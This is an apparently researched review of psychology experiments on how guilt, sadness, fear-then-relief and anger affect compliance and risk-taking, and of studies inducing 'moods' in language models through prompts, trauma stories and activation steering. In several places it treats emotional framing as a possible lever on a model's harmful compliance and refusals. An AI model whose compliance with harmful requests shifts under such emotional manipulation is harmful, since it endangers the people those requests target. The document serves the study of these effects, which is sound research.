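Embarrassment seems to make people more compliant, much as guilt does. Robert Apsler (1975) had students do silly things, such as dancing alone and imitating a child's tantrum, while another student watched. These embarrassed students then volunteered for more days of a tedious survey than students who had done ordinary tasks. It didn't matter whether the person asking had seen them, so they weren't only trying to repair their image with the witness.

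### Helping in order to feel better

The effect of sadness is less clear. In 1973 Robert Cialdini and two colleagues proposed the negative state relief model. Most people learn to feel good about helping others, so according to the model, a sad person may help in order to feel better.

According to Berkowitz, this kind of helping is most likely when the favour is easy and seems likely to do some good, when people believe their mood can change, and when they don't feel too bad to begin with. The model therefore does not predict that sad people will agree to anything. Adding up columns of numbers for somebody else's professor was unlikely to cheer them up, which may be why Berkowitz's sad participants did so little of it. By the same reasoning, happy people can refuse a request that might spoil their mood. Alice Isen and Stanley Simmonds (1978) found that people in a good mood rarely agreed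 to read something aloud if they expected it to make them sad.

Psychologists have argued for decades about the relief account. In 1987 Michael Carlson and Norman Miller pooled the existing experiments in a modified meta-analysis, which they called a "mega-analysis". They found that guilt increased helping but sadness and general bad feeling did not, and that the results did not support the relief account. Cialdini and Fultz (1990), in *Interpreting the Negative Mood-Helping Literature via "Mega"-Analysis*, disputed the method and pointed out that earlier experiments had confirmed the account. Miller and Carlson replied the same year. Dempsey and Mann later found the defence of the relief account "not altogether convincing".

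A much larger body of evidence suggests that sadness does increase helping, but only slightly. In *A Three-Level Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Sadness and Prosocial Behavior*, Fan and Cheng (2025) combined 70 results from 41 studies with 10,173 participants and found an average correlation of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.18). They contrast this with the larger correlations that earlier meta-analyses found for shame (0.22) and guilt (0.36).

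A correlation of 0.13 means sadness accounts for less than 2% of the variation in helping. Individual results ranged from −0.46 to 0.58, and about three quarters of the variation between them reflected real differences rather than chance. Age explained some of these differences, as the correlation was close to zero in toddlers and strongest in young adults (0.19). The way researchers made people sad did not explain them. Fan and Cheng suspect that it matters how demanding the favour is, but the studies didn't distinguish easy favours from demanding ones well enough to test this.

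Their analysis covers sharing, donating and comforting as well as compliance, and some of the studies measured how sad people generally are instead of making them sad. So it is evidence that sad people are slightly kinder than average, not that they are easier to persuade. It also doesn't show that they help in order to feel better, because sadness might also make people more sympathetic.

### When fear suddenly lifts

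Being on edge can make people comply even when nobody has upset them much. In an experiment by Arnie Cann and Jill Blackwelder (1984), a stranger asked students to deliver notes to a friend in another part of the building. Of those asked in a corridor, 45% agreed, compared with 80% of those asked just outside a public toilet, where an approach from a stranger is more unsettling. Dolinski suggests that refusing would have made an uncomfortable moment worse, or that the students were too flustered to think properly. But high arousal alone can't be enough, because anger also involves high arousal and seems to lower compliance.

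The effect of fear on compliance is clearest just after the fear ends. In one of the five experiments in *"Fear-Then-Relief" Procedure for Producing Compliance*, Dolinski and Nawrat (1998) put a paper that looked like a police fine behind the windscreen wipers of illegally parked cars. When drivers picked it up, they saw that it was an advertisement for a hair-growth product or an appeal for blood donors. Other drivers found the same paper taped to the car door, where police never leave fines. A student then asked each driver to fill in a survey about traffic.

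| What the driver found | Agreed to the survey |
|---|---|
| Advertisement behind the wiper | 56% |
| Blood donation appeal behind the wiper | 68% |
| Advertisement on the door | 34% |
| Blood donation appeal on the door | 40% |
| Nothing | 36% |

Each group had 50 drivers. Across both kinds of paper, 62% of drivers who had a false alarm agreed, compared with 37% of those who found the paper on the door. The odds ratio is about 2.8, larger than the 1.9 for the hard quiz and trolling. Drivers who had received a real fine, and so felt fear without relief, did not show the effect.

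Dolinski and Nawrat think that when fear suddenly ends, people are briefly unable to think about what they are doing. Fear prepares a person to freeze or flee, and when the danger vanishes, that plan no longer makes sense, but the person does not yet have another. To test this, they blew a whistle at jaywalkers, who would have expected a police officer but saw a civilian. A collector then asked them for money, giving no reason, an empty reason ("because we have to collect as much money as possible"), or a real one (a holiday camp for children with mental disabilities).

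| Reason given | Donated after the whistle | Donated without the whistle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 11% |
| Empty | 76% | 15% |
| Real | 72% | 59% |

People gave readily only when they heard a real reason, unless they had just heard the whistle, in which case an empty reason worked as well as a real one. When given the empty reason, 8% of jaywalkers who had just heard the whistle asked questions, compared with 57% of those who had not.

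Dolinski and other colleagues tested the explanation further in *Fear-then-relief, mindlessness, and cognitive deficits*. When they made relieved people think about what they were doing, compliance fell to the control group's level. In another experiment, people who had just been frightened took longer to detect emotional expressions on faces.

These findings make it doubtful that bad feeling itself increases compliance. In a telephone experiment that Nawrat and Dolinski published in 2007, a caller told some people that the phone company owed them money and others that they owed the company. She then told half of each group that this was a mistake. Finally, she asked everyone to move the receiver to their other ear, supposedly to test the sound quality. People who were told of the mistake complied far more often, whether the original news was good or bad. People who still expected to pay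 a bill hardly ever complied. A prompt modelled on these experiments would therefore need a threat that disappears. A story that stays frightening to the end would not test the same thing, and the results for drivers with real fines suggest that it would have little effect.

### Requests to do something wrong

In nearly all these experiments, researchers asked people for something harmless, such as paper, signatures, donations or an afternoon's tedious work. The few experiments in which they asked people to do something wrong give little reason to expect the same effects for such requests.

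Guilt is the best example of a bad feeling that makes people more likely to do what they are asked. Paul Konoske, Sandra Staple and Richard Graf (1979) made some participants feel guilty by arranging for them to knock over a pile of carefully sorted computer cards. The researchers then asked participants to telephone people about future experiments. Some of the calls were simple reminders. Others required the caller to lie by claiming to have taken part in a frightening experiment and found it not at all unpleasant. Guilty participants offered to make more of the reminder calls than the control group did, but not more of the dishonest ones.

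McMillen, Jackson and Austin (1974), in *Effects of positive and negative requests on compliance following transgression*, had found something similar. They induced half of a group of 50 women students to cheat on a test, then asked each student to circulate a petition. Cheating increased compliance when the petition was for a socially desirable cause, but not when it was for an undesirable one. Only 22 students received the undesirable petition, however, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect among them. The researchers think people comply after a transgression to restore their self-esteem, which another bad deed wouldn't do.

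Good moods seem to have the same limit as guilt. Berkowitz cites research by Isen in which happy people were no more willing than others to go along with a request to hurt someone. Both guilt and happiness therefore appear to make people more willing to do good deeds, rather than more obedient.

Fear followed by relief could have a different effect. If people comply because they have stopped checking the reasons for a request, they might agree to a harmful request as easily as to one made without a good reason. Dolinski compares the effect to an interrogation in which a suspect starts to confess after a kind police officer replaces a brutal one. But the experiments on drivers, jaywalkers and telephone customers used only harmless requests, so the effect on harmful ones remains a guess.

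The most direct evidence on bad feeling and harmful orders comes from studies based on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. *Neuroticism and Negative Affect Influence the Reluctance to Engage in Destructive Obedience* (Zeigler-Hill, Southard and colleagues, 2013) used blasts of noise instead of shocks, with 33 students. The students most reluctant to continue reported the most negative feeling during the session and scored low on neuroticism, a lasting tendency to feel anxious and upset.

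This is only weak evidence that distress helps people resist, because the researchers measured distress during the session and did not induce it beforehand. Students who had already decided that the experiment was wrong may have become upset because the experimenter kept telling them to go on. In that case, the distress was a result or a sign of their resistance. The distress was also integral to the decision rather than incidental, since hurting someone is a good reason to feel bad. A sample of 33 is very small for a finding that depends on a combination of personality and mood.

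None of the experiments on anger or sadness described here asked people to do something wrong, though Konoske and colleagues came closer to such a test with guilt. The reluctance of angry and sad people to do favours is therefore only weak evidence that they would also refuse to do harm. A mood that makes someone less willing to help a stranger may also make them care less about whom a request might hurt.

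## Does a bad mood make people, or models, take more risks?

The effect of a bad mood on how much risk people take varies. It seems to make them smoke and drink more, but frightened people tend to choose safer gambles. In an experiment with 7,000 people, film clips changed viewers' emotions but not how they gambled. In experiments on language models, adding emotion often shifts a model's choices, but the shifts differ between models and only weakly match what people do.

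### Cigarettes and gambles

The best evidence that a bad mood increases risk-taking comes from studies of unhealthy habits. A meta-analysis of 91 studies found that inducing negative feelings increased smoking, drinking and similar behaviour by an average of *d* = 0.29. The effect was 0.30 for negative mood and 0.48 for stress.

The link looks weaker in daily life. *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers* pooled 16 results on people who were trying to quit smoking and reported their feelings through the day. The odds ratio for a lapse when they felt bad was 1.10 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.24). A second method of analysis gave 1.12, which was just statistically significant. These moods arose naturally, so craving a cigarette may have caused some of the bad feeling.

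Fear appears to make people more careful. Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020), in *The influence of fear on risk taking*, combined 136 results from 9,544 participants and found that more fearful people took less risk (*r* = 0.22). In some of the studies, people chose between options such as a certain $10 and a 50% chance of $20. In others, they estimated how likely or how bad an event such as a car accident would be.

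The 0.22 figure is too high for a mood induction because it includes studies of people who are generally anxious or have an anxiety disorder. Experiments that induced fear averaged only 0.15, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.30, so induced fear reduces risk-taking about as much as negative feelings increase smoking and drinking.

The individual results ranged from −0.52 to 0.84, and Wake and colleagues could explain little of this variation. The studies that frightened people most did not find significantly larger effects (*r* = 0.11), although they should have if fear itself makes people cautious. In decision-making tasks, however, the average effect was 0.31 when people could win real rewards and 0.14 when the stakes were imaginary. The stakes are always imaginary for a language model, so even one that copied human behaviour perfectly might show only the smaller effect.

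### Why fear and anger might work in opposite ways

According to Lerner's appraisal-tendency framework, angry and frightened people interpret events differently and carry that interpretation over to whatever they consider next. An angry person feels certain and in control, so the outcome of a bet seems more predictable and the danger smaller. The same bet looks more dangerous to a frightened person. Sadness involves less certainty and control than anger, but it also involves loss, which may make people want a reward to make up for it.

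The evidence for this theory is mixed. Reviewers who pooled 28 experiments on incidental emotions in 2022 found that different emotions had different effects, but the pattern only partly matched the theory's predictions. If anger increases risk-taking, frightened people should also differ more from angry people than from people in a neutral state. Wake and colleagues instead found a smaller average difference with an angry comparison group (0.13) than with a neutral one (0.25), although the two averages did not differ significantly.

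Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the 2001 studies that made the theory well known. With 780 participants, they confirmed its predictions about how optimistic people are in general, and about positive and ambiguous events in particular, but not its predictions about negative events or about whether people prefer a gamble to a safe option. So the theory may describe people's beliefs about risk better than their choices. The replication also provides little evidence about passing moods, because it concerned how fearful or angry people are by disposition, as explained in a reviewer's report published with Chambers (2024), *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

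In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking*, Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues (2017) induced anger by having participants write about something that had made them angry and watch a matching film clip. Participants then played a game in which they pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned five cents, but if a balloon burst, they lost everything it had earned. In the first experiment, with 106 people, angry participants took more risk than sad or neutral ones, and the sad and neutral groups behaved alike. This is what we would expect if risk-taking depends more on how certain and in control people feel than on how unpleasant their emotion is.

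Two further experiments found no overall effect of anger. Across all three experiments, the average effect was *d* = 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.65. Anger increased risk-taking among men (0.54) but not among women (−0.21, not significant). This difference may not be reliable, because the groups were small and it did not appear in the first experiment. Pumping more also tended to increase earnings in this game, and angry men earned more than calm ones, so taking more risk was not a mistake.

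A later study with the same balloon game found almost the reverse of what the theory predicts. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023), in *Incidentally elicited multiple, discrete emotions have differential effects on risky behavior*, used photographs to make people angry, disgusted, afraid, happy or sad. The frightened and sad participants, taken together, took more risk than the angry and disgusted ones. Matsumoto and Wilson suggest that fear and sadness push people to recover from a threat or a loss, while anger and disgust narrow their attention to one target. The difference disappeared when the game involved less uncertainty, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that fear makes people cautious and anger makes them bold.

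### Gambling to feel better

According to the mood-maintenance account, happy people may turn down a bet that could spoil their mood, while unhappy people have less to protect and may gamble in the hope of feeling better. This resembles the idea that sad people help others in order to feel better themselves. It contradicts Forgas's affect infusion model, which, when applied to risk, implies that cheerful people expect bets to turn out well and therefore take more of them.

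Some recent evidence fits the mood-maintenance account. In *Chasing emotional losses*, Bennett, Fulton and Forbes (2024) found that negative feeling was associated with more risk-seeking, both across people and within the same person over time.

The account may also explain why research on habits and gambles conflicts. A cigarette or a drink offers quick relief, so people who feel bad have a reason to want one. A small lottery in a laboratory offers much less comfort. If that is right, "risk-taking" is a misleading name for what a bad mood increases, because people would want the relief and put up with the risk to get it.

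### Larger tests with real money

The broader evidence suggests that most induced emotions have very little effect on how much financial risk people take. *Emotions and financial risk-taking in the lab* (2023) combined 114 results from 26 articles. Fear made people slightly more averse to risk, while happiness, sadness and anger had no effect on average.

For *Incidental emotions and financial risk-taking*, Dong, Dreber and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed plan in advance and ran an experiment with 7,000 people. Participants watched film clips meant to induce calm, happiness, fear with anxiety, sadness, or a mixture of sadness, anger and disgust, and then made decisions that affected their pay. A control group made the same decisions without watching a clip, and a separate group rated the emotions in the clips. The clips had large effects on the intended emotions but no detectable effect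 on risk-taking.

This is the strongest single result on the question, but it isn't quite conclusive. Dong and colleagues did not test anger alone, so opposite effects of anger and sadness could have cancelled out, though the fear condition doesn't have this problem. Film clips may also change feelings without changing decisions much. In the meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues, six results from experiments with frightening videos averaged 0.08, while six from experiments with frightening written scenarios averaged 0.32. If written scenarios do work better, that would matter for prompts, which are also written, but six results are too few to show it.

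Fictional films may also produce a simpler feeling than real events do. In *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2025) compared three videos shown to 186 students: a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef, a frightening scene from *The Shining*, and one using news reports from the 1990s about BSE, or "mad cow disease", which can infect people who eat contaminated beef. After a short writing task, students priced two lotteries with a £12 prize, one with a 50% chance of winning and the other with unknown odds.

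| Change in price compared with the documentary | Known odds | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, all students | −£0.16 | −£0.42 |
| BSE news, all students | −£0.48 | −£0.59 |
| *The Shining*, men | −£0.49 | −£0.76 |
| BSE news, men | −£0.91 | −£1.18 |

Across all students, only the effect of the BSE footage on the lottery with unknown odds was statistically significant. Men valued both lotteries significantly less after the BSE footage. They also valued the lottery with unknown odds less after *The Shining*. Women's valuations barely changed. But the three groups included only 86 men in total, and the difference between men's and women's responses to the BSE footage was clearly significant only when the odds were unknown.

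Fear doesn't explain these results well. *The Shining* raised students' fear by about 2.2 points on a 0-to-8 scale. The BSE footage raised it by only 1.0 but had the larger effect. Among men who watched *The Shining*, a loss of calm, pleasant feeling predicted lower lottery prices, but an increase in fear did not. For the BSE footage, Masters and colleagues found no emotion that reliably accounted for the change. They call this part of the analysis exploratory because the sample was small.

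Their experiment is therefore modest evidence that a reaction to real events can affect an unrelated decision, but poor evidence that a particular emotion causes this. The students also watched old news about a crisis that no longer threatened them, which is very different from making a decision during one.

### Language models in a card game

Some models treat risk differently from people even without emotion in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people and models bet on which type of box held a coin. People bet more as the odds improved. Two of the models bet around 90% whatever the odds, and others kept their bets moderate or low. Mood is supposed to change, among other things, how people respond to the odds, and a model whose bets hardly vary with the odds lacks that response.

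In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of emotion with the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game psychologists have used on people since 1994. The player draws 100 times from four decks without being told how they differ. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money overall because of heavy penalties, while the other two pay $50 a draw and make money overall. A good player gradually moves to the second pair, so the score is the number of draws from those decks minus the number from the first pair.

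To induce an emotion, the researchers asked a model to imagine and describe a scene that would produce it, without naming it. They then left this text in the conversation as the model's own statement while it played the game. The main experiments used four fairly small models, including GPT-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B, in three set-ups. One only showed the model its past results, while the others had it write out its reasoning or keep notes on strategy. Before the game, the models rated the scenes' pleasantness and arousal roughly as the researchers intended, though such ratings are weak evidence of a mood.

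Ho and colleagues compared the models with people in a 2008 experiment by Marieke de Vries and others, in which happy people improved quickly early in the game and sad people improved more gradually. The models did not show this pattern. Happiness, sadness, anger and anxiety had no consistent effect on their scores, and most differences were smaller than the ordinary variation between games. However, 18 games per configuration may well be too few to detect a small effect like those in the human meta-analyses.

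Anger changed how some models explored the decks. In the set-up that showed only past results, two Qwen models tried fewer decks in the first ten rounds when the scene was angry (*d* = −0.85 and −0.87). One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, also settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier. GPT-oss-20b and Llama tried more decks. Scores did not change significantly over the next stage of the game.

GPT-oss-20b behaved a little more like an angry gambler when it kept strategy notes. After a bad start, the angry version was slower to move away from the losing decks than the neutral version, which Ho and colleagues describe as lower sensitivity to penalties. But the result was significant only in that model, and the card game does not distinguish an appetite for risk from stubbornness or poor learning.

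Ho and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Julian Coda-Forno and others that used a two-armed bandit, a game where the player repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Inducing anxiety made the model explore more. Trying both machines is a sensible way to reduce uncertainty, so this result does not necessarily conflict with human caution, though it seems to at first.

### Steering emotions in economic games

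Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered models' activations toward anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness or surprise. They built each steering vector from people's descriptions of events that had caused the emotion. The 23 small models then made choices in games about trust, cooperation, bargaining and bidding, many of them rewritten as episodes from strategy games or situations at work.

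They scored the choices in two ways. First, they measured how far each choice moved from the neutral one, as a share of the possible range. If a model could offer between £0 and £10 and changed its offer by £2, the shift was 0.2. Second, they gave each shift a plus sign if it went in the direction that research on people predicts and a minus sign if it went the other way, then averaged the results. This comparison relies on published findings about people, since no human participants played these versions of the games.

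The models' choices shifted a lot, but mostly not in the same direction as people's. For example, when Llama-3.2-1B reasoned before choosing, its choices shifted by 0.39 on average, but it scored only 0.06 for shifting in the human direction. Gemma-3-4B's choices shifted by 0.25, and it scored 0.00.

In a control test, random vectors moved Llama-3.2-1B's choices by 0.40 and Gemma-3-4B's by 0.25, about as much as the emotion vectors did, so most of the movement seems to come from disturbing the model at all. Disturbance is a weaker explanation for the human-like part of the shift, because random vectors scored only about 0.01 on it in Llama-3.2-1B. In some models, then, the emotion vectors carry a little information about how people behave.

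This experiment is a poor test of the difference between fear and anger, because the fear vector may have produced little that resembled fear. When Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time in a family of Qwen models and asked which emotion the model felt, "anger" became the most likely answer in 20 of 88 layers at a strength of 1. "Fear" did not become the most likely answer in any layer until they raised the strength to 15. The main experiment used strengths of only 0.6 to 1.5, though it steered many layers at once, which has a stronger effect.

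### Human behaviour or a familiar story?

Neither experiment clearly reproduces the human finding that fear makes people more cautious and anger makes them take more risks. Even if one did, the model might be repeating a stereotype without any change in its attitude to risk. Its training text contains many stories in which angry people act rashly and frightened people hold back, and probably summaries of the psychology research too.

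Large human experiments are useful here because emotions don't always affect people's behavior in the ways we expect. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, frightened participants gambled much like everyone else. If a model became far more cautious after reading a frightening film script, its behavior would be closer to what people write about fear than to what participants did in that experiment.

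Some of the results from economic games would fit the stereotype that angry people refuse insulting offers. Several models came closest to the expected human pattern when they had to accept or reject another player's offer to divide some money. Zamba2-2.7B, for instance, scored 0.34 in that game. Scores were near zero or slightly negative in a bidding game where players can keep spending to avoid admitting a loss. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that standard versions of such games probably appear in training data, which is one reason they rewrote them.

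Reasoning aloud also made the choices less stable. With emotional steering, 18 of the 23 models shifted more when they reasoned first. But random vectors also had larger effects with reasoning in 19 of the 23 models, so much of the increase probably has nothing to do with emotion. In the Qwen3 models, longer reasoning came with more emotional words and larger shifts, possibly because the models took on an angry or frightened role while reasoning and then chose as that character would.

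Anger made Qwen2.5-7B commit to a deck early and GPT-oss-20b commit late. A shared stereotype can't fully explain these opposite results, since it should push different models in the same direction. The results look more like quirks of particular models and set-ups.

Researchers can also make models take more risks without using emotional prompts. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) found that models gambled more recklessly when they could choose the size of their bets or set their own profit goal. An emotional scene that mentions ambition or a need to win might therefore increase betting because of the goal it suggests rather than the emotion. A fair comparison would use a scene with the same ambition but a calm narrator.

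### Who bears the risk

Gambling is an imperfect analogy for harmful compliance, because a model that helps with a fraud stakes nothing of its own. Researchers can ask a model to imagine a stake, as *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) does by having models rate, from −50 to +50, how they would feel if they won or lost a sum of money. But a harmful request offers the model no such bet, so there is none for a mood to make more or less attractive.

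Deciding whether to answer a doubtful request is more like judging danger than placing a bet. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports that emotional steering changed a model's criterion for assessing hazards in images, meaning the amount of evidence it needed before calling something dangerous. Lowering the criterion produces more correct warnings but also more false alarms. If fear lowered a model's criterion for harmful requests, a frightening story would increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Anger might do the opposite. A person's willingness to bet £6 on a lottery is weak evidence for either prediction, because both concern judgements about harm to other people.

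## How can one tell whether a prompt has changed a model's "mood"?

Nobody can yet tell for certain. Researchers usually put an emotional text in the prompt and then give the model an anxiety questionnaire. Its score generally goes up, but after a frightening story the model may just be answering in the voice of the frightened narrator. A mood should also affect responses that have nothing to do with the story, and the evidence that prompts have this wider effect is much weaker.

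### The first anxiety questionnaires

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues started this line of research with *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), which used a 21-item questionnaire designed to measure anxiety in people. Each item is a statement, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", with four possible answers from "almost never" to "almost always".

Before trying to change the scores, they checked that the scores were stable. They presented each item with its answers in all 24 possible orders and wrote a reworded version of it. Six of the twelve models answered consistently enough to continue, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Claude-2 failed because its answers to the original and reworded items barely correlated (0.11).

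The induction texts were passages of about 100 words written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The anxious ones described things that made the writer anxious, such as public speaking, and the neutral ones gave facts, such as who invented the chocolate chip cookie. The researchers placed one passage before each questionnaire item. All six models scored higher after anxious passages than after neutral ones. Four also scored higher after anxious passages than with no passage. GPT-3 and Falcon, whose scores were already high without a passage, did not.

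These increases look less like a mood because the questionnaire was the "trait" version, which asks how someone generally feels. A minute spent thinking about public speaking should hardly change a person's answers to such questions. The increases make more sense if the model was describing an anxious character, the one who had just written about sweaty palms.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for effects on an unrelated task, using questions that the model could not answer from the information given. In one, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. Choosing either person counted as a biased answer.

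Models gave more biased answers after both anxious and neutral passages. Compared with no passage, the regression coefficient was 0.62 for anxious passages (an odds ratio of about 1.9) and 0.71 for neutral ones (about 2.0). Passages that produced higher anxiety scores were also linked to slightly more bias, with a coefficient of 0.08 (an odds ratio of 1.08) for each unit of the score. Apart from that small link, a neutral passage about the history of the cookie increased bias about as much as an anxious one about the fear of public speaking. Without neutral passages for comparison, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of anxiety.

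GPT-4 and Claude-1 also showed no link between anxiety scores and bias. For GPT-4, this may be because its training data included the bias questions.

### Trauma stories and relaxation exercises

*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) used a more suitable questionnaire, which asks how the respondent feels right now. Each of its 20 items, such as "I am tense", is scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80. In people, a total up to 37 means little or no anxiety and 45 or more means high anxiety.

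GPT-4 scored 30.8 with no added text. The researchers then gave it one of five first-person stories of about 300 words, based on material for training psychologists and psychiatrists. In another condition, they followed the story with one of five relaxation exercises of similar length, including a winter scene and one that GPT had written to suit chatbots.

| Story | Score after the story | Average score after story and relaxation |
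|---|---|---|
| Car accident | 61.6 | 40.2 |
| Ambush | 65.0 | 41.8 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 43.6 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 39.2 |
| Military | 77.2 | 61.6 |

(The last column averages the paper's individual scores. They come to 45.3 overall, slightly more than the 44.4 that the paper reports.)

The stories more than doubled GPT-4's score, to 67.8 on average, and the relaxation exercises removed over half of the increase. The exercise GPT wrote itself worked best, bringing the average down to 35.6. Two neutral control texts showed that the content of the texts mattered, not only their presence. A passage about two-chamber legislatures produced lower scores than any of the stories, and an extract from a vacuum cleaner manual, placed after a story, did little to reduce the score.

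Although these results look a lot like a person becoming upset and then calming down, GPT-4 answered each item in a separate prompt containing the whole story, so no feeling had to carry over from one question to the next. A more mundane explanation for the effect of relaxation is that the prompt now contained a frightened passage followed by a calm one, and the answers fell between the two. Ben-Zion and colleagues themselves use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers on the scale.

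### Scoring an item from probabilities

Asking a model to fill in a questionnaire has practical problems too. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) notes that answers can depend heavily on a prompt's wording and format, and that models sometimes write an explanation when they should choose an option. A newer method doesn't ask the model for an answer. *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models* (Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues, 2024) explains it with the item "Has it happened that people whom you counted on disappointed you?"

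They first find the word that carries the attitude, here "disappointed". They add words with a similar meaning ("deceived", "failed") and opposites ("helped", "supported", "backed"). Then they combine each of these with eight frequency words, from "never" to "always".

Each combination becomes a pair of sentences, such as "People whom I counted on disappointed me" and "It always happened to me". A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another gives the probability that the second follows from the first. Strictly speaking, it doesn't follow. But a pessimist might conclude from one disappointment that people always let them down, and the method looks for a similar leaning in the model. These are some of the probabilities for one model:

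| Frequency word | "disappointed" | "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| rarely | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| often | 0.944 | 0.898 |
| always | 0.409 | 0.004 |

"Often" gets a high probability with either attitude word, so the raw figures partly reflect how common "often" is in ordinary language. To correct for this, the researchers rescale the probabilities across the attitude words and then across the frequency words, so that the eight values for each attitude word add up to 1. If the model had no leaning, each value would be 0.125. After rescaling, the value for "always" is 0.1261 with "disappointed" and 0.1215 with "supported".

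Finally, they give each frequency word a weight, *w*, according to how strongly it indicates the trait. Writing *P*(*l*|*s*) for the rescaled value of frequency word *l* with attitude word *s*, the item's score is

score = Σ *P*(*l*|*s*) × *w*(*l*) / (number of attitude words × number of frequency words),

where the sum covers only attitude words that keep the item's original meaning.

Kuznetsov and colleagues used a version for chatbots based on the probabilities of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. They filled in the text "Question: ... Answer: ..." with each possible answer and multiplied the probabilities that the model assigned to that answer's tokens. If "very often" consisted of two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, for example, its joint probability would be 0.1. They gave positive weights to answers that indicate distress and negative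 weights to the others. Longer answers tend to have lower joint probabilities, but that applies equally with and without a frightening story, so it shouldn't create a difference between the two.

This method can detect shifts too small to change the model's chosen answer, and it prevents the model from responding with a disclaimer that it has no feelings. But it needs access to token probabilities, so Kuznetsov and colleagues could apply it to only five of their ten models.

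Some evidence suggests that the scores measure something coherent. Across 88 models, mostly small ones that were not chatbots, Reuben and colleagues found that anxiety and depression scores correlated at 0.77, much as they do in people. They then trained seven models further on 200 gloomy sentences, which significantly raised both scores and lowered a measure of "sense of coherence", or how manageable and meaningful life seems. Training on hate speech had no significant effect, which suggests that the scores respond to more than negative language. That comparison is weak, though, because it covers only seven models, and hate speech still lowered the coherence score by 0.65, close to the 0.81 for gloomy text.

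The scores also don't distinguish well between a passing mood and a lasting condition. In Kuznetsov and colleagues' experiment, every frightening story raised the score for current anxiety to between 0.86 and 1.15 standard deviations above average. But the stories also raised the scores for chronic worry and depression, often by as much. Reading about a car crash would not give a person weeks of depression. The researchers interpret high scores as "semantic alignment", meaning that the model's likely words resemble the language of distress. This interpretation is sensible even though the scores also predict harmful compliance.

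### Answering in the story's voice

The main objection to both ways of scoring is that a model can give the expected answer whatever its own state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that human writing is full of descriptions of inner experience, so a model can learn which answers go with which situations. For example, it can learn that people who have just survived an ambush say they are tense. Reading the model's probabilities only measures this learned pattern more precisely.

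Role-play makes this harder to judge, because a model can produce anxious text on request. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, researchers told GPT-4 to mimic either an anxious or a non-anxious person. The anxious version wrote far more negative messages (*d* = 1.58). A first-person story in the prompt could also act as an instruction to play a role, even if it doesn't state one.

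Researchers can at least measure how much a role contributes. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) describes giving models the same questionnaire items under neutral instructions and under instructions to simulate a human. With the trauma stories, researchers could similarly ask the model to answer once for itself and once for the narrator. If the two sets of answers were nearly the same, both would describe the narrator. Researchers could also tell the story in the third person, which leaves no "I" for the model to adopt. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) uses third-person passages for this reason when measuring emotion inside models.

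### People also say what the experimenter expects

Human mood research has long faced a similar problem with demand characteristics, the cues that show participants what an experimenter expects. The psychiatrist Martin Orne made the term well known in 1962. In one demonstration, his participants added up rows of random digits for hours, even when told to tear up each finished sheet. People that willing to comply may well report sadness after a sad film whether or not they feel it.

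An experiment that Orne published with Karl Scheibe in 1964 is closer to the questionnaire problem. Participants spent four hours alone in the same ordinary room. The researchers gave some of them a medical check, a release form and a "panic button", which implied that the experience might be disturbing. These participants showed more of the symptoms then associated with sensory deprivation than those who believed they were in a control group.

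Mood researchers have responded by measuring things that are harder to fake. In 1996 Rainer Westermann and colleagues combined 250 effects of mood inductions on adults. The effects were smaller when the experimenters had controlled for demand characteristics or had not told participants the purpose of the study. Effects on behaviour were smaller than effects on self-reports, but still above zero. Demand characteristics therefore seem to explain some but not all of what people report.

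Experimenters can also hide the connection between the induction and the measurement from human participants. The students in Berkowitz's experiment thought it was over when someone asked them to add up columns of numbers. This is much harder to arrange with a model, because the story and the questionnaire are in the same input. A model could also give anxious answers simply because they fit a frightening story, even if nothing in the prompt reveals what the researcher wants.

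Orne's research on hypnosis suggests another control. He asked some people to fake being hypnotised, and whatever they could imitate was no longer good evidence of hypnosis. The equivalent for a model is an instruction to answer as an anxious person would. If that instruction produces the same scores as a trauma story, the scores are not evidence that the story did more than set a role.

### Matched stories

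A fair control text should differ from the emotional one only in its emotion. A vacuum cleaner manual is a poor control for a story about an ambush because it has no people or plot, so many things besides fear could explain why a model responds differently to the story.

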